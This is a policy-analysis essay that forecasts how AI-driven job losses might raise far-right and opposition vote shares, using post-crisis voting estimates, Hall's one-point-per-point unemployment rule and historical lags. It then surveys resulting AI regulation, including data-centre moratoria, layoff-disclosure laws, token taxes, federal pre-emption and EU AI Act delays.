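Suppose a far-right party won 15% of the vote in a country's last election, and AI then displaces workers about as quickly as employers shed them after 2008. Based on the post-crisis estimates of Funke and colleagues, the party would win between 16% and 21% five years later, depending mainly on which kind of past slump the job losses resemble. The timing of the shift depends on how fast employers replace workers and when countries hold elections.

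### A worked forecast

The estimates are in log points, so the forecast multiplies the party's old share by a power of e (about 2.718):

new share = old share × e^(θ/100)

Here θ is the estimated change in log points five years after output peaks. For a financial recession it is 32.8, and e^0.328 is about 1.39, so 15% becomes 20.8%. The same sum for the other kinds of slump gives much smaller gains:

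| If AI job losses act like | θ | Far-right share after five years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a financial recession | 32.8 | 20.8% | 17.6% to 24.7% |
| a non-financial disaster | 11.6 | 16.8% | 13.3% to 21.4% |
| a normal recession | 7.5 | 16.2% | 14.9% to 17.5% |

The ranges come from adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors before converting to shares. The standard error for disasters is 12.15, so θ could plausibly lie between −12.2 and 35.4. The party might therefore lose support after a disaster, or gain as much as it would after a financial crisis.

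The simpler regression, which compares post-crisis years with all other years, estimates a gain of 4.9 percentage points regardless of a party's starting share. A party starting at 15% would therefore reach 19.9%, with a range of 15.3% to 24.5%. These gains are in addition to any the party would have made without a slump.

The choice of class affects the forecast far more than the rounding of θ. Rounding θ from 32.8 to 33 moves the forecast by 0.04 of a point, while swapping a financial recession for a normal one moves it by 4.6 points. The choice is hard because AI job losses don't fit any of the three classes well. Output falls in all three, but it would rise in jobless prosperity. The data also don't separate the classes cleanly. If financial recessions and disasters had the same effect, chance would still produce a gap as wide as the one in the table about 15% of the time.

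If AI job losses would act like a financial crisis with probability p, and like a normal recession otherwise, the forecast is 16.2 + 4.6p percent. That is about 17.6% if p is 30% and 19.4% if p is 70%. The evidence on mechanisms supports a lower p if the banks stay open and the government replaces lost incomes, and a higher p if white-collar workers default on their mortgages or tax receipts collapse.

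Two other estimates complicate the choice. In the data since 1950, the figure for disasters is 28.9 log points, which would take the party to 20.0%, almost as high as after a financial crisis. But the range is 12% to 33%, and the estimate depends heavily on a few unusual cases, such as Japan's. By contrast, the newer calculation by Federle and colleagues finds that a banking crisis adds only about 1.6 percentage points to all radical parties together, so even someone certain that AI would act like a banking crisis might forecast no more than 16.6%.

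The ranges also describe the average country, and individual countries have differed widely from it. The Dutch Party for Freedom rose from 5.9% of the vote in 2006 to 15.5% in 2010, after the 2008 crisis, while the Sweden Democrats rose from 2.9% to 5.7% over the same period. Italy's Northern League rose from 1.3% in 1987 to 8.7% in 1992, with a banking crisis in between. The year-five regression accounts for only about 12% of the variation in far-right votes, so a forecast for one country should be much less precise than the table suggests.

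### Parties that are already large

Multiplying the old share by 1.39 is reasonable for a party near the size of those in the data, which averaged about 6% of the vote before a crisis. It makes less sense for a large party, since one at 30% would rise to 42% and one at 75% would rise to an impossible 104%.

The proportional and additive methods agree for a party at about 12.6% and diverge on either side. A compromise is to multiply the odds, meaning the ratio of the party's voters to everyone else. Going from 6% to 8.3%, as the crisis estimate implies, multiplies the odds by 1.42. Applying the same factor to larger parties gives forecasts that can never pass 100%:

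| Starting share | Multiply the share by 1.39 | Add 4.9 points | Multiply the odds by 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.3% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 20.8% | 19.9% | 20.1% |
| 30% | 41.6% | 34.9% | 37.9% |
| 40% | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.7% |

For a party that starts at 15%, the three methods differ by less than a point, but for one that starts at 40% they differ by more than ten. Nobody has tested which is right for large parties, because few far-right parties in the record were large before a crisis began.

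There are also political reasons to expect smaller gains. A party at 30% has already won over many of the discontented voters who would otherwise switch to it in a slump, and the rest are probably harder to convince. It may also be in government, in which case voters would blame it for the job losses.

### Unemployment and the president's party

The United States needs a different method, since the crisis data record its far right as zero. In his May essay for Free Systems, Hall cites recent estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. He sets the threshold for a real backlash at a two-point rise in unemployment that the public blames on AI, which would lower the Republican vote by about two points in 2028. Donald Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania in 2024 by less than two points each, and a two-point shift from him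 to Kamala Harris would have cut each margin by four.

Hall calls the two-point figure "obviously arbitrary". He chose it because a swing of that size can decide an election, and he has no evidence that anger rises sharply at that point. He adds that the link between the economy and votes has weakened as American politics has become more partisan, and that a backlash might help Republicans. The estimates also don't cover jobless prosperity.

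Hall predicts a "complete wipeout" of the Republicans if unemployment rises five or six points, as it did in the Great Recession. Amodei's scenario of 10–20% unemployment would mean a rise of 6 to 16 points from the current 4%. Hall thinks no estimate applies to a rise that large, though he expects double-digit electoral swings and perhaps a realignment like the New Deal's.

The one American case on that scale fits the one-for-one rule well. Herbert Hoover's share of the vote fell from 58% in 1928 to 40% in 1932, while unemployment rose from about 4% to more than 20%. The rule did worse in 2008, when the Republican share was five points lower than in 2004 but unemployment on election day was only about one point higher. An unpopular war and a banking crisis that had been unfolding for weeks probably explain much of the difference.

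The unemployment rate could also miss much of the damage. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), 61.8% of American adults were in the labour force that month. That is roughly 171 million people, so Hall's two-point threshold would mean about 3.4 million more people looking for work. If those 3.4 million gave up looking instead, unemployment would stay at about 4% and participation would fall to about 60.6%. They would not count towards Hall's threshold, though their families and neighbours would be no less angry.

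The crisis estimates forecast how much the far right gains, while Hall's rule forecasts how much the party in power loses. Where mainstream parties govern, the far right could gain much of what they lose. In the United States, Republicans will hold the White House in 2028, so the rule implies a gain for the Democrats, including their populist wing.

### How long have voters taken to react?

The year-by-year crisis estimates suggest that voters react to a sudden crisis at the first election after it begins. Suppose they moved by the full 33 log points at that election and then stayed there. If every country voted every four years and slumps began at random points in the cycle, a quarter of countries would have voted after one year, half after two and all after four. The average gain in years one to five would then be 8, 16, 25, 33 and 33 log points. Funke and colleagues estimate 8, 16, 21,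 28 and 33. The match is only rough because real parliamentary terms vary.

Slower shocks have taken longer to show up in politics:

| Shock | When it began | Political reaction | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| German slump and austerity | First emergency cuts in July 1930 | Nazis win 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932 | Two months to two years |
| Hungarian debt crisis | Forint falls from autumn 2008 | Far right goes from 2% to 17% in April 2010 | About a year and a half |
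| British austerity | Welfare cuts from 2010 | UKIP gains in 2014; Leave wins in 2016 | Four to six years |
| China shock | China joins the World Trade Organization in December 2001 | More conservative Republicans in Congress by 2010; Trump wins in 2016 | Nine to fifteen years |

A reaction followed in all four cases, so they cannot show how often none follows. The starting dates are also debatable. The German slump began before the cuts, and counting from 1929 would add about a year to the delay.

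Election dates explain much of the difference between Germany and Britain. Germans voted in four national elections between September 1930 and March 1933, so their reactions to each stage of the slump quickly changed the makeup of parliament. In Britain's 2015 general election, the voting system gave UKIP one seat for about 13% of the vote. Its supporters had more effect in the 2014 European election, which used proportional representation, and in the Brexit referendum, whose date the government chose.

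A party also has to be ready to take up the cause. The Nazis were already campaigning when Germany's banks failed, and Jobbik was when the forint fell. American workers hurt by Chinese imports had no such party, and a new one has little chance in a two-party system. Their discontent affected presidential politics on a large scale only when a candidate campaigned on it and won the Republican nomination.

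Government policy can delay a backlash or prevent it. British austerity reached many households years after the banks had failed, and the "bedroom tax" began only in 2013. Hungary's government did nothing for foreign-currency borrowers before the 2010 election, which left the issue to Jobbik. In the pandemic, by contrast, governments replaced lost incomes within weeks, and most kept public support.

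The speed of the loss and the ease of explaining it also matter. A Hungarian family with a loan in Swiss francs saw its payments jump from one month to the next and knew why. Chinese competition closed American factories one at a time over a decade, and workers at each one could blame the managers.

Voters reacted to the China shock sooner than Trump's victory suggests. Collins and Gertken, in *AI disruption points to higher taxes on big tech*, say that Western voters took about 16 years to react, but they cite no study. Autor and colleagues found effects on Congress well before 2016. Colantone and Stanig found that European regions shifted towards the radical right in response to imports from only the previous two years. Sixteen years is closer to how long a major party took to win a campaign centred on the job losses.

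Collins and Gertken expect a faster reaction to AI, in the 2026–28 election cycle, if job losses spread from young workers to older and better-paid ones. They reason that voters now know populists can win and that politicians know they can gain by courting the people who lose out. The argument is plausible because the parties and slogans that took years to form after 2001 already exist. But few people based their votes on jobs in the 2026 half of the cycle, and the job losses that would test the prediction have not yet happened.

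### Effects that last a working lifetime

Junior staff have fared worst so far in occupations exposed to AI, and a bad start to their careers may shape their politics for decades. The economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo studied Americans who had lived through a severe recession between the ages of 18 and 25, when people are thought to form many of their political views. Long afterwards, these people were still more likely to attribute success to luck, support redistribution and distrust public institutions.

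Funke and colleagues interpret the study as showing that distrust draws people to the right and support for redistribution draws them to the left. They note that this is hard to square with their own finding that only the far right gains after a crisis. The two findings may be compatible, because an election soon after a crash reflects voters of every age, while the effect on the young grows as they replace older voters.

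People aged 18 to 25 are about an eighth of American adults, and they vote less than their elders. Even if a bad start to their careers permanently moved their votes by five points, the national result would change by only about 0.6 of a point. After a recession, the next group of school-leavers finds work. But if AI kept junior hiring weak for ten years, it would affect everyone who was between 18 and 25 at any time in that decade, more than twice as many people. The far right's gains after financial crises mostly faded within ten years, whereas this shift would still be growing at that point.

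### How fast could displacement come?

Forecasts of unemployment around 2030 range from barely any change to levels the United States has not had since the 1930s. Hall cites the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and factory work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for unemployment was 6%, a rise from the current 4% that would only just reach Hall's threshold.

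In the same scenario, the economists also forecast a fall in labour-force participation from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. By the institute's figures, one percentage point of participation is about 2.76 million people, so the fall amounts to nearly ten million. Some of them would retire anyway, but many would be out of work without counting as unemployed, so the 6% excludes them.

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but still expected growth and employment to stay close to past trends. Their main reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity.

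Anthropic's economists reach similar figures for most scenarios. *What will our economic future look like?*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, uses a model that treats jobs as bundles of tasks and estimates how many people would have to change occupation as AI takes tasks over. In the modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, according to the technical report (Jones, Sacher et al., 2026). In the extreme one, the economy grows by 15% a year and unemployment reaches about 12%. Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 Americans about what they expected AI to do and fed their answers into the model. The typical answers implied unemployment of about 5%, while about a tenth of respondents held views that matched the extreme scenario.

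Anthropic assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The model also leaves out business cycles, financial disruption, lost consumer demand and government policy, through which past crises did much of their political damage. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought AI might speed up technical progress more than the model allows.

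Applying Hall's one-for-one rule to these forecasts shows how much turns on the pace:

| Forecast for about 2030 | Unemployment | Votes lost by the governing party |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, modest scenario | 0.1 points higher | 0.1 points |
| Anthropic, typical survey answers | about 5% | 1 point |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid scenario | 6% | 2 points |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | about 12% | 8 points |
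| Dario Amodei | 10–20% | 6 to 16 points |

The last two rows lie far outside the range of the data behind the rule, so they indicate only that the shift would be very large.

Forecasts of the technology have moved much faster than forecasts of jobs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

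Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The surprise is a reason to take fast timelines seriously, but it is also a sign that these forecasts can change a lot within a few months.

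The economists' 14% may well be too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, as events they expected within six months took six to eighteen.

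If Amodei's five-year warning from 2025 slipped by the same proportion, unemployment would reach 10–20% between 2030 and 2040. This stretches the rule a long way, because Todd scored predictions about what AI can do, and employers may take years to use what is already possible. A sound forecast could therefore combine the AI Futures Project's pace for the technology with a pace for jobs closer to the economists'.

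A 1964 warning about automation is a reason to be cautious about predicting dates. In Free Systems' *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION*, Hall recalls that a group including economist Gunnar Myrdal and chemist Linus Pauling wrote to President Johnson that year, saying automation would soon end the need for most people to work and asking for drastic measures. By 1969 American unemployment had fallen to 3.5%. Hall still thinks this time could be different, partly because of what coding agents can already do.

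### The elections of 2027 to 2029

Mass displacement has not begun, so France's presidential election in the spring of 2027 will come too early for voters to react to it. The United States votes in November 2028, and Germany and Britain are due to elect new parliaments by 2029.

For Hall's threshold to matter in 2028, American unemployment would have to rise from 4% to 6% in about 23 months. At the current size of the labour force, that means roughly 150,000 more unemployed people each month. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is close to zero. Payrolls would therefore have to shrink by at least 100,000 a month for almost two years. Current estimates are that AI is eliminating 11,000 to 13,000 jobs a month, so even allowing for hiring freezes that these estimates may leave out, displacement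 would have to speed up roughly tenfold.

If AI able to do all office work appeared at the end of 2027, employers would have ten months to act on it before the US election. The German and British elections would follow within about a year. If voters behaved as they did after financial crises, they would react at the first election after the job losses became obvious. The effect of a shock in 2028 would therefore probably show up in 2029, before most governments had settled on a response. A far-right party that started at 15% could then make most of its gain in one election, rather than over five years as the average path suggests.

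The country could reach the threshold sooner in a recession, even without a leap in AI. Every American recession of the past half-century has raised unemployment by two points or more. If another came before November 2028, voters might blame AI for job losses that would have happened anyway.

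## How could a backlash change the regulation of AI?

Some banking crises have led to major laws, and others have left parliaments too divided to pass much. A backlash to AI job losses could have either effect. So far American governors, state legislators and towns have restricted AI more than Congress has. The European Union has postponed some of its AI rules, although most people in the European countries surveyed want more oversight.

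### Why crises lead to laws, and why the laws weaken

The American stock market crashed in October 1929, but Congress did not regulate it until 1933. By then voters had replaced the president and given the Democrats large majorities. Ferdinand Pecora, the lawyer running a Senate investigation, had also questioned leading bankers under oath, and the head of National City Bank had resigned after it emerged that he had sold shares to his wife to avoid income tax. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies disclose their finances when they sold shares to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress acted faster after the 2008 crisis, passing the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act created an agency to protect consumers of financial services, limited banks' trading with their own money and tightened supervision of the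 largest banks.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that an industry usually gets its way on technical subjects that voters ignore, because it has the expertise and lobbies persistently. He calls this "quiet politics". He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers generally got the rules they wanted while the public wasn't watching. Once the public pays attention to an issue, politicians can win votes by opposing the industry, and its expertise counts for less. A financial crash draws public attention to bank regulation almost overnight.

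But a crash also changes who sits in parliament. Mian and colleagues found that parliaments become more fragmented after banking crises. They concluded that the resulting stalemate makes major reform less likely, because more parties have to agree and governments have fewer votes of their own. Divided government has a similar effect in a two-party system. Dodd-Frank passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39 while Democrats held the White House and both chambers. Four months later they lost the House of Representatives, after which a law of that scope would probably have been impossible.

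Laws that do pass tend to weaken later. The legal scholar John Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which rules tighten after a crash and loosen as people forget it. Banks stay organised because each has a great deal at stake, while savers and taxpayers, who each have only a little at stake, lose interest. Dodd-Frank left the details of nearly 400 rules to regulators, who had finished only about half of them four years later. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in 2023.

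A strong law is most likely when one party controls the legislature while voters are still angry and a draft bill already exists. The law lasts longer if it leaves little for regulators to settle, or if it creates an institution that people come to rely on, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is more than ninety years old. Stalemate is more likely if the shock splits the parties or arrives under divided government.

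### What would voters ask for?

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI at work, a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and South Korea. In every country a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

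An experiment in the survey varied what AI did to jobs and profits, and measured how strictly people wanted governments to regulate AI in the workplace. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. It fell sharply when firms also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario affected answers across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded to it as strongly as anyone else.

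The result about profits is surprising because Hall expects jobless prosperity to make voters furious with the people getting rich. Perhaps people object less to job losses that produce profits a government could tax and share. If so, a boom that companies visibly profit from might produce less demand for strict workplace rules than a wave of layoffs that benefit nobody. The boom could still produce demands for higher taxes on those companies, which the experiment did not measure. Participants were also responding to imagined scenarios, in 2025 or earlier, when fewer people had seen AI do their own work.

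Another experiment suggests that people may want rules without doing much to get them. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

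However, the statements did not mobilise people. Willingness to sign a petition on the subject fell by about three points among those who read an optimistic or balanced message. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did, and just over half of those chose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have hesitated to campaign on AI. Their participants had read only a few paragraphs, though, and a politician who campaigns after real layoffs may have more success.

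When people act, they may prefer restriction to compensation. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Politicians also rarely mention compensation in parliament.

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen have argued that firms such as Amazon gain political power because people who rely on a service resist rules that might spoil it. There is little sign so far that AI users will defend AI companies in this way. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans want more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% want less. Those who want more include 61% of Republicans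 and a majority of even the heaviest AI users.

### Restricting data centres and protecting professions

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the American think tank the Brookings Institution, sorts the ideas in circulation into four kinds. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" encourage employers and workers to make less vulnerable choices, "buffers" soften the harm, and "shifts" change the role of paid work or the ownership of wealth. Brookings says the current mixture of ideas does not amount to a plan.

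Restrictions on data centres have advanced furthest. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a statewide moratorium. It halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The moratorium will last up to a year and was imposed because of concerns about the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to restrict construction, and Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Most of the restrictions in force are local. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium, but none has been enacted.

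Organised labour does not fully support these measures. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, told reporters that "data centers will be built" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). The federation is writing its own AI bill. A moratorium divides union members, because construction workers gain from the building boom while others fear for their jobs.

A second kind of restriction reserves particular work for people. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community-college teachers and mental-health professionals, and Brookings reports similar bills in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. Several states have also followed the example of a 2024 California law requiring human judgement when algorithms shape sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. Such protection tends to go to professions whose clients could come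 to harm. Programmers and data-entry clerks, who are among the most exposed to AI, would find it hard to argue that replacing them puts clients at risk.

They would also find it hard to bargain for protection. Fewer than 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and earlier Brookings research found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to be unionized. Hollywood screenwriters won the best-known agreement limiting AI after a long strike in 2023.

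### Making employers disclose AI layoffs

Disclosure is a milder demand, and it has attracted support from both parties. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states now make employers disclose AI's part in layoffs. New York's legislature has gone further by passing the AI Labor Information Act, which would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. In August its sponsors were still asking Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Congress, the proposed AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act has sponsors from both parties, and *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a Republican and a Democratic senator pressing for better statistics.

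Layoff notices, like the job-cut count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, would depend on employers' own explanations and miss jobs that disappear when a firm stops hiring. The New York bill could capture some of those jobs because it covers the whole workforce.

Official notices that name AI as the reason for a layoff could still change the politics, because they would give the public the clear story that Hall thinks a backlash needs.

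### Taxes, wealth funds and shorter weeks

Taxes could pay for compensation or discourage firms from replacing people, and a proposal that does one may not do the other. Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show the danger. The most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of national income, is:

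(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable earnings shrink when tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5 and half of all income goes to capital owners, the ceiling is 40%. If 80% goes to them, the ceiling falls to about 18%, however high the government sets the rate.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that AI companies already count to bill customers. Under a 10% tax, a company that charged a dollar for tokens would owe the government ten cents. The cloud company running the model would check the count from outside. If that check failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model itself. Countries without AI companies could also collect the tax, because it would apply where people use the tokens.

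A compute tax is similar to a token tax but applies to the calculations that chips perform. Irwin and colleagues judge it equally easy to audit but more likely to hold back innovation. They accept that companies running models on their own machines would be hard to tax, and that nobody has yet measured how much of a token tax customers would pay through higher prices.

The larger weakness for workers is that the tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that buys an AI system for its own production would pay nothing. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to raise money without distorting investment. But it would also cover an insurer that replaces clerks with software, so the tax would do little to slow displacement. The tax would mainly raise money for compensation, and the amount would depend on how much consumers spend on AI.

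No American government has adopted a token tax, though New York legislators have introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers or deny those companies subsidies. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a bill to create a federal trust fund for workers and communities, financed by the companies that benefit most from AI. Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from the Teamsters union and the American Federation of Teachers. The fund would pay for training and a stronger safety net, so the bill is mostly about compensation.

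A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of AI companies' profits that doesn't depend on wages. OpenAI has suggested a national fund seeded partly by AI companies, and Anthropic favours a capital account for every American. OpenAI has also proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. Several rich countries have tested four-day weeks, some with good results, but Brookings considers such ideas marginal in American debate. Neither the funds nor the shorter week is close to becoming law.

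### States, Washington and Brussels

Most American rules on AI and work come from the states, so their future depends on whether Congress overrides them, a power known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption have since tried again. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another, by Senate negotiators, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block dangerous models and override state laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President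 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The AI industry has an interest in a single set of federal rules, and Culpepper's theory suggests it is more likely to get them when the public isn't paying attention. A separate vote on stopping states from regulating AI attracts attention, and the industry lost one by a nearly unanimous margin. The same measure placed deep inside a long bill, in exchange for federal safety powers, would probably attract less.

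Anger about jobs would make such a bargain harder, but it might not produce a strong federal law. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who has rejected new AI guardrails. Unless job losses persuade members of both parties to support a far-reaching law, Congress probably cannot pass one before 2029. Governors and state legislators can act sooner, so they are the most likely source of new rules in the first years of a backlash.

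Europe has moved the other way by delaying some of its AI rules. The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that employers use to recruit, monitor or dismiss people. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A European Trade Union Confederation article in Social Europe, *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, blames sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry for the law's treatment of machinery.

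The postponement resembles the downward half of Coffee's curve, except that the rules weakened before they took effect. It also shows that general public support does little to protect a regulation. Majorities in every EU country Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed wanted an AI regulator, but few voters follow the compliance dates of an EU law. If displacement became visible before December 2027, legislators would find another delay much harder to defend.

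### Should anyone prepare in advance?

AI companies have already begun to propose terms for a settlement. Altman has compared OpenAI's package, which also includes a robot tax, to the Progressive Era and the New Deal. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy options that include taxes on compute and aid for displaced workers, modelled on the aid given to people hurt by trade. In June 2026 it published a framework that matches policies to economic scenarios.

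Hall, in Free Systems, thinks that advance settlements of this kind will fail. He argues that powerful groups have rarely handed down lasting social contracts. Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from populists such as Huey Long, a Louisiana senator who wanted to cap fortunes. Hall also doubts that the public would accept terms written by the companies responsible for the disruption, and compares the proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. He expects that after real job losses people would demand bans on AI in whole sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, much higher taxes and the break-up of AI companies, and that a 32-hour week would seem modest by comparison.

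The historical argument is less decisive than Hall suggests. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883 partly to weaken the socialists, and it has outlasted several regimes. But Bismarck could make the insurance compulsory because he ran a government, while AI companies can only make promises. Their proposals may still be useful as drafts for later legislation. Experts who had worked on Wisconsin's 1932 unemployment insurance law later helped write the Social Security Act of 1935.

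Hall wants AI companies to focus on measurement. They have data on how people use AI, and governments need to get better at counting lost jobs and identifying which were lost to AI. Good statistics would let the people affected negotiate with good information instead of having the companies set the terms for them. Legislators could then pass laws that take effect only when measured unemployment crosses a threshold. Companies might, for example, commit to sharing profits with displaced workers if that happens. Such measures cost little if displacement never comes, and they bind politicians and companies before a crisis changes their incentives.

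One bill that already works on this principle is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced in October 2026. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) presents it as a safeguard against AI job losses. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as a doubling. The trigger avoids the hardest measurement problem because it doesn't require proof that AI took the jobs. But the full extension would start only when unemployment was about 2.5 points above Hall's threshold for a backlash, which is about 6%.

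Automatic triggers have a discouraging record. Since 1970 American law has extended unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high. The original trigger counts only people drawing benefits, so it misses those whose benefits have run out, and Congress has passed a separate temporary programme in nearly every recession since. A trigger works poorly if it relies on a poor statistic, and legislators can repeal it before it takes effect.

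*The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (Powell, 2026) describes the same difficulty in Britain as a "timing trap". Ministers cannot realistically make large spending changes before the damage appears, but by then tax revenue may have collapsed. Powell's think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, has scenarios ranging from no British jobs lost to eight million. Britain is particularly exposed because finance and professional services, which AI threatens, pay much of its tax, while the companies likely to profit are mostly foreign. Powell therefore wants ministers to prepare several tax plans now, because the right one depends on whether AI companies or the firms that use AI end up with the profits.

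In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht worries less about timing than about the quality of the ideas. He finds no proposal that a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce as a bill tomorrow. A basic income replaces wages but not purpose or bargaining power, and a majority of Americans opposed it in 2020. Few voters would see a guaranteed share of computing power as a substitute for a job. Rules that force companies to keep people involved would slow those companies down and expose them to competitors. Unless better ideas emerge, Leicht expects politicians to reuse old ones, such as tariffs, break-ups of large companies and the limits on automation that dockworkers have won at American ports.

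The Kelly and Wyden bills partly meet Leicht's criticism, since they are real legislation with mainstream sponsors. But they mostly extend familiar programmes, and would help people between jobs more than people whose occupation had disappeared. Leicht's suggestions are more modest than his criticism. He would combine measures, for instance limiting adoption to allow time for AI that assists workers, and would support industries likely to need displaced workers. Hall also wants researchers to test alternatives now, because politicians in a crisis adopt whatever policies are available. He disagrees with the companies mainly over who should choose among the options, and when.

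### Would anger about jobs help or hinder rules on catastrophic risk?

Some AI rules address dangers other than job loss, such as AI that helps people make weapons or that escapes human control. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht expects jobs to push these subjects aside. He recalls that when companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, journalists repeatedly asked about unemployment, even after executives had made sweeping predictions about the technology. Legislators have limited time, and a bill on safety tests at AI laboratories does not help people who have lost their jobs.

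In polls, voters show no sign of seeing a conflict between protecting workers and controlling AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In the Iowa and Ohio poll that Stanciuc describes, 85% and 87% of likely voters supported government safety tests before companies release a model. But polls let people support everything at once, so they don't show which policy Congress would drop if it had time for only one bill.

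Advocates of safety rules can take some hope from past crises, because angry legislators often pass large packages with room for other causes. Dodd-Frank required companies to disclose their use of certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours. This had nothing to do with the banking crisis, but its supporters had a proposal ready when a large bill came along.

Safety campaigners would have to decide whether to take a side, and Leicht describes three options. They could ally with workers who fear displacement, as they did in 2024 when they sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for a Californian safety bill. That could bring votes, but it would make it harder to persuade a government close to the technology industry. They could instead ally with the industry and risk sharing in the backlash against it. If they stayed neutral, both sides might care too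 little to pass their proposals.

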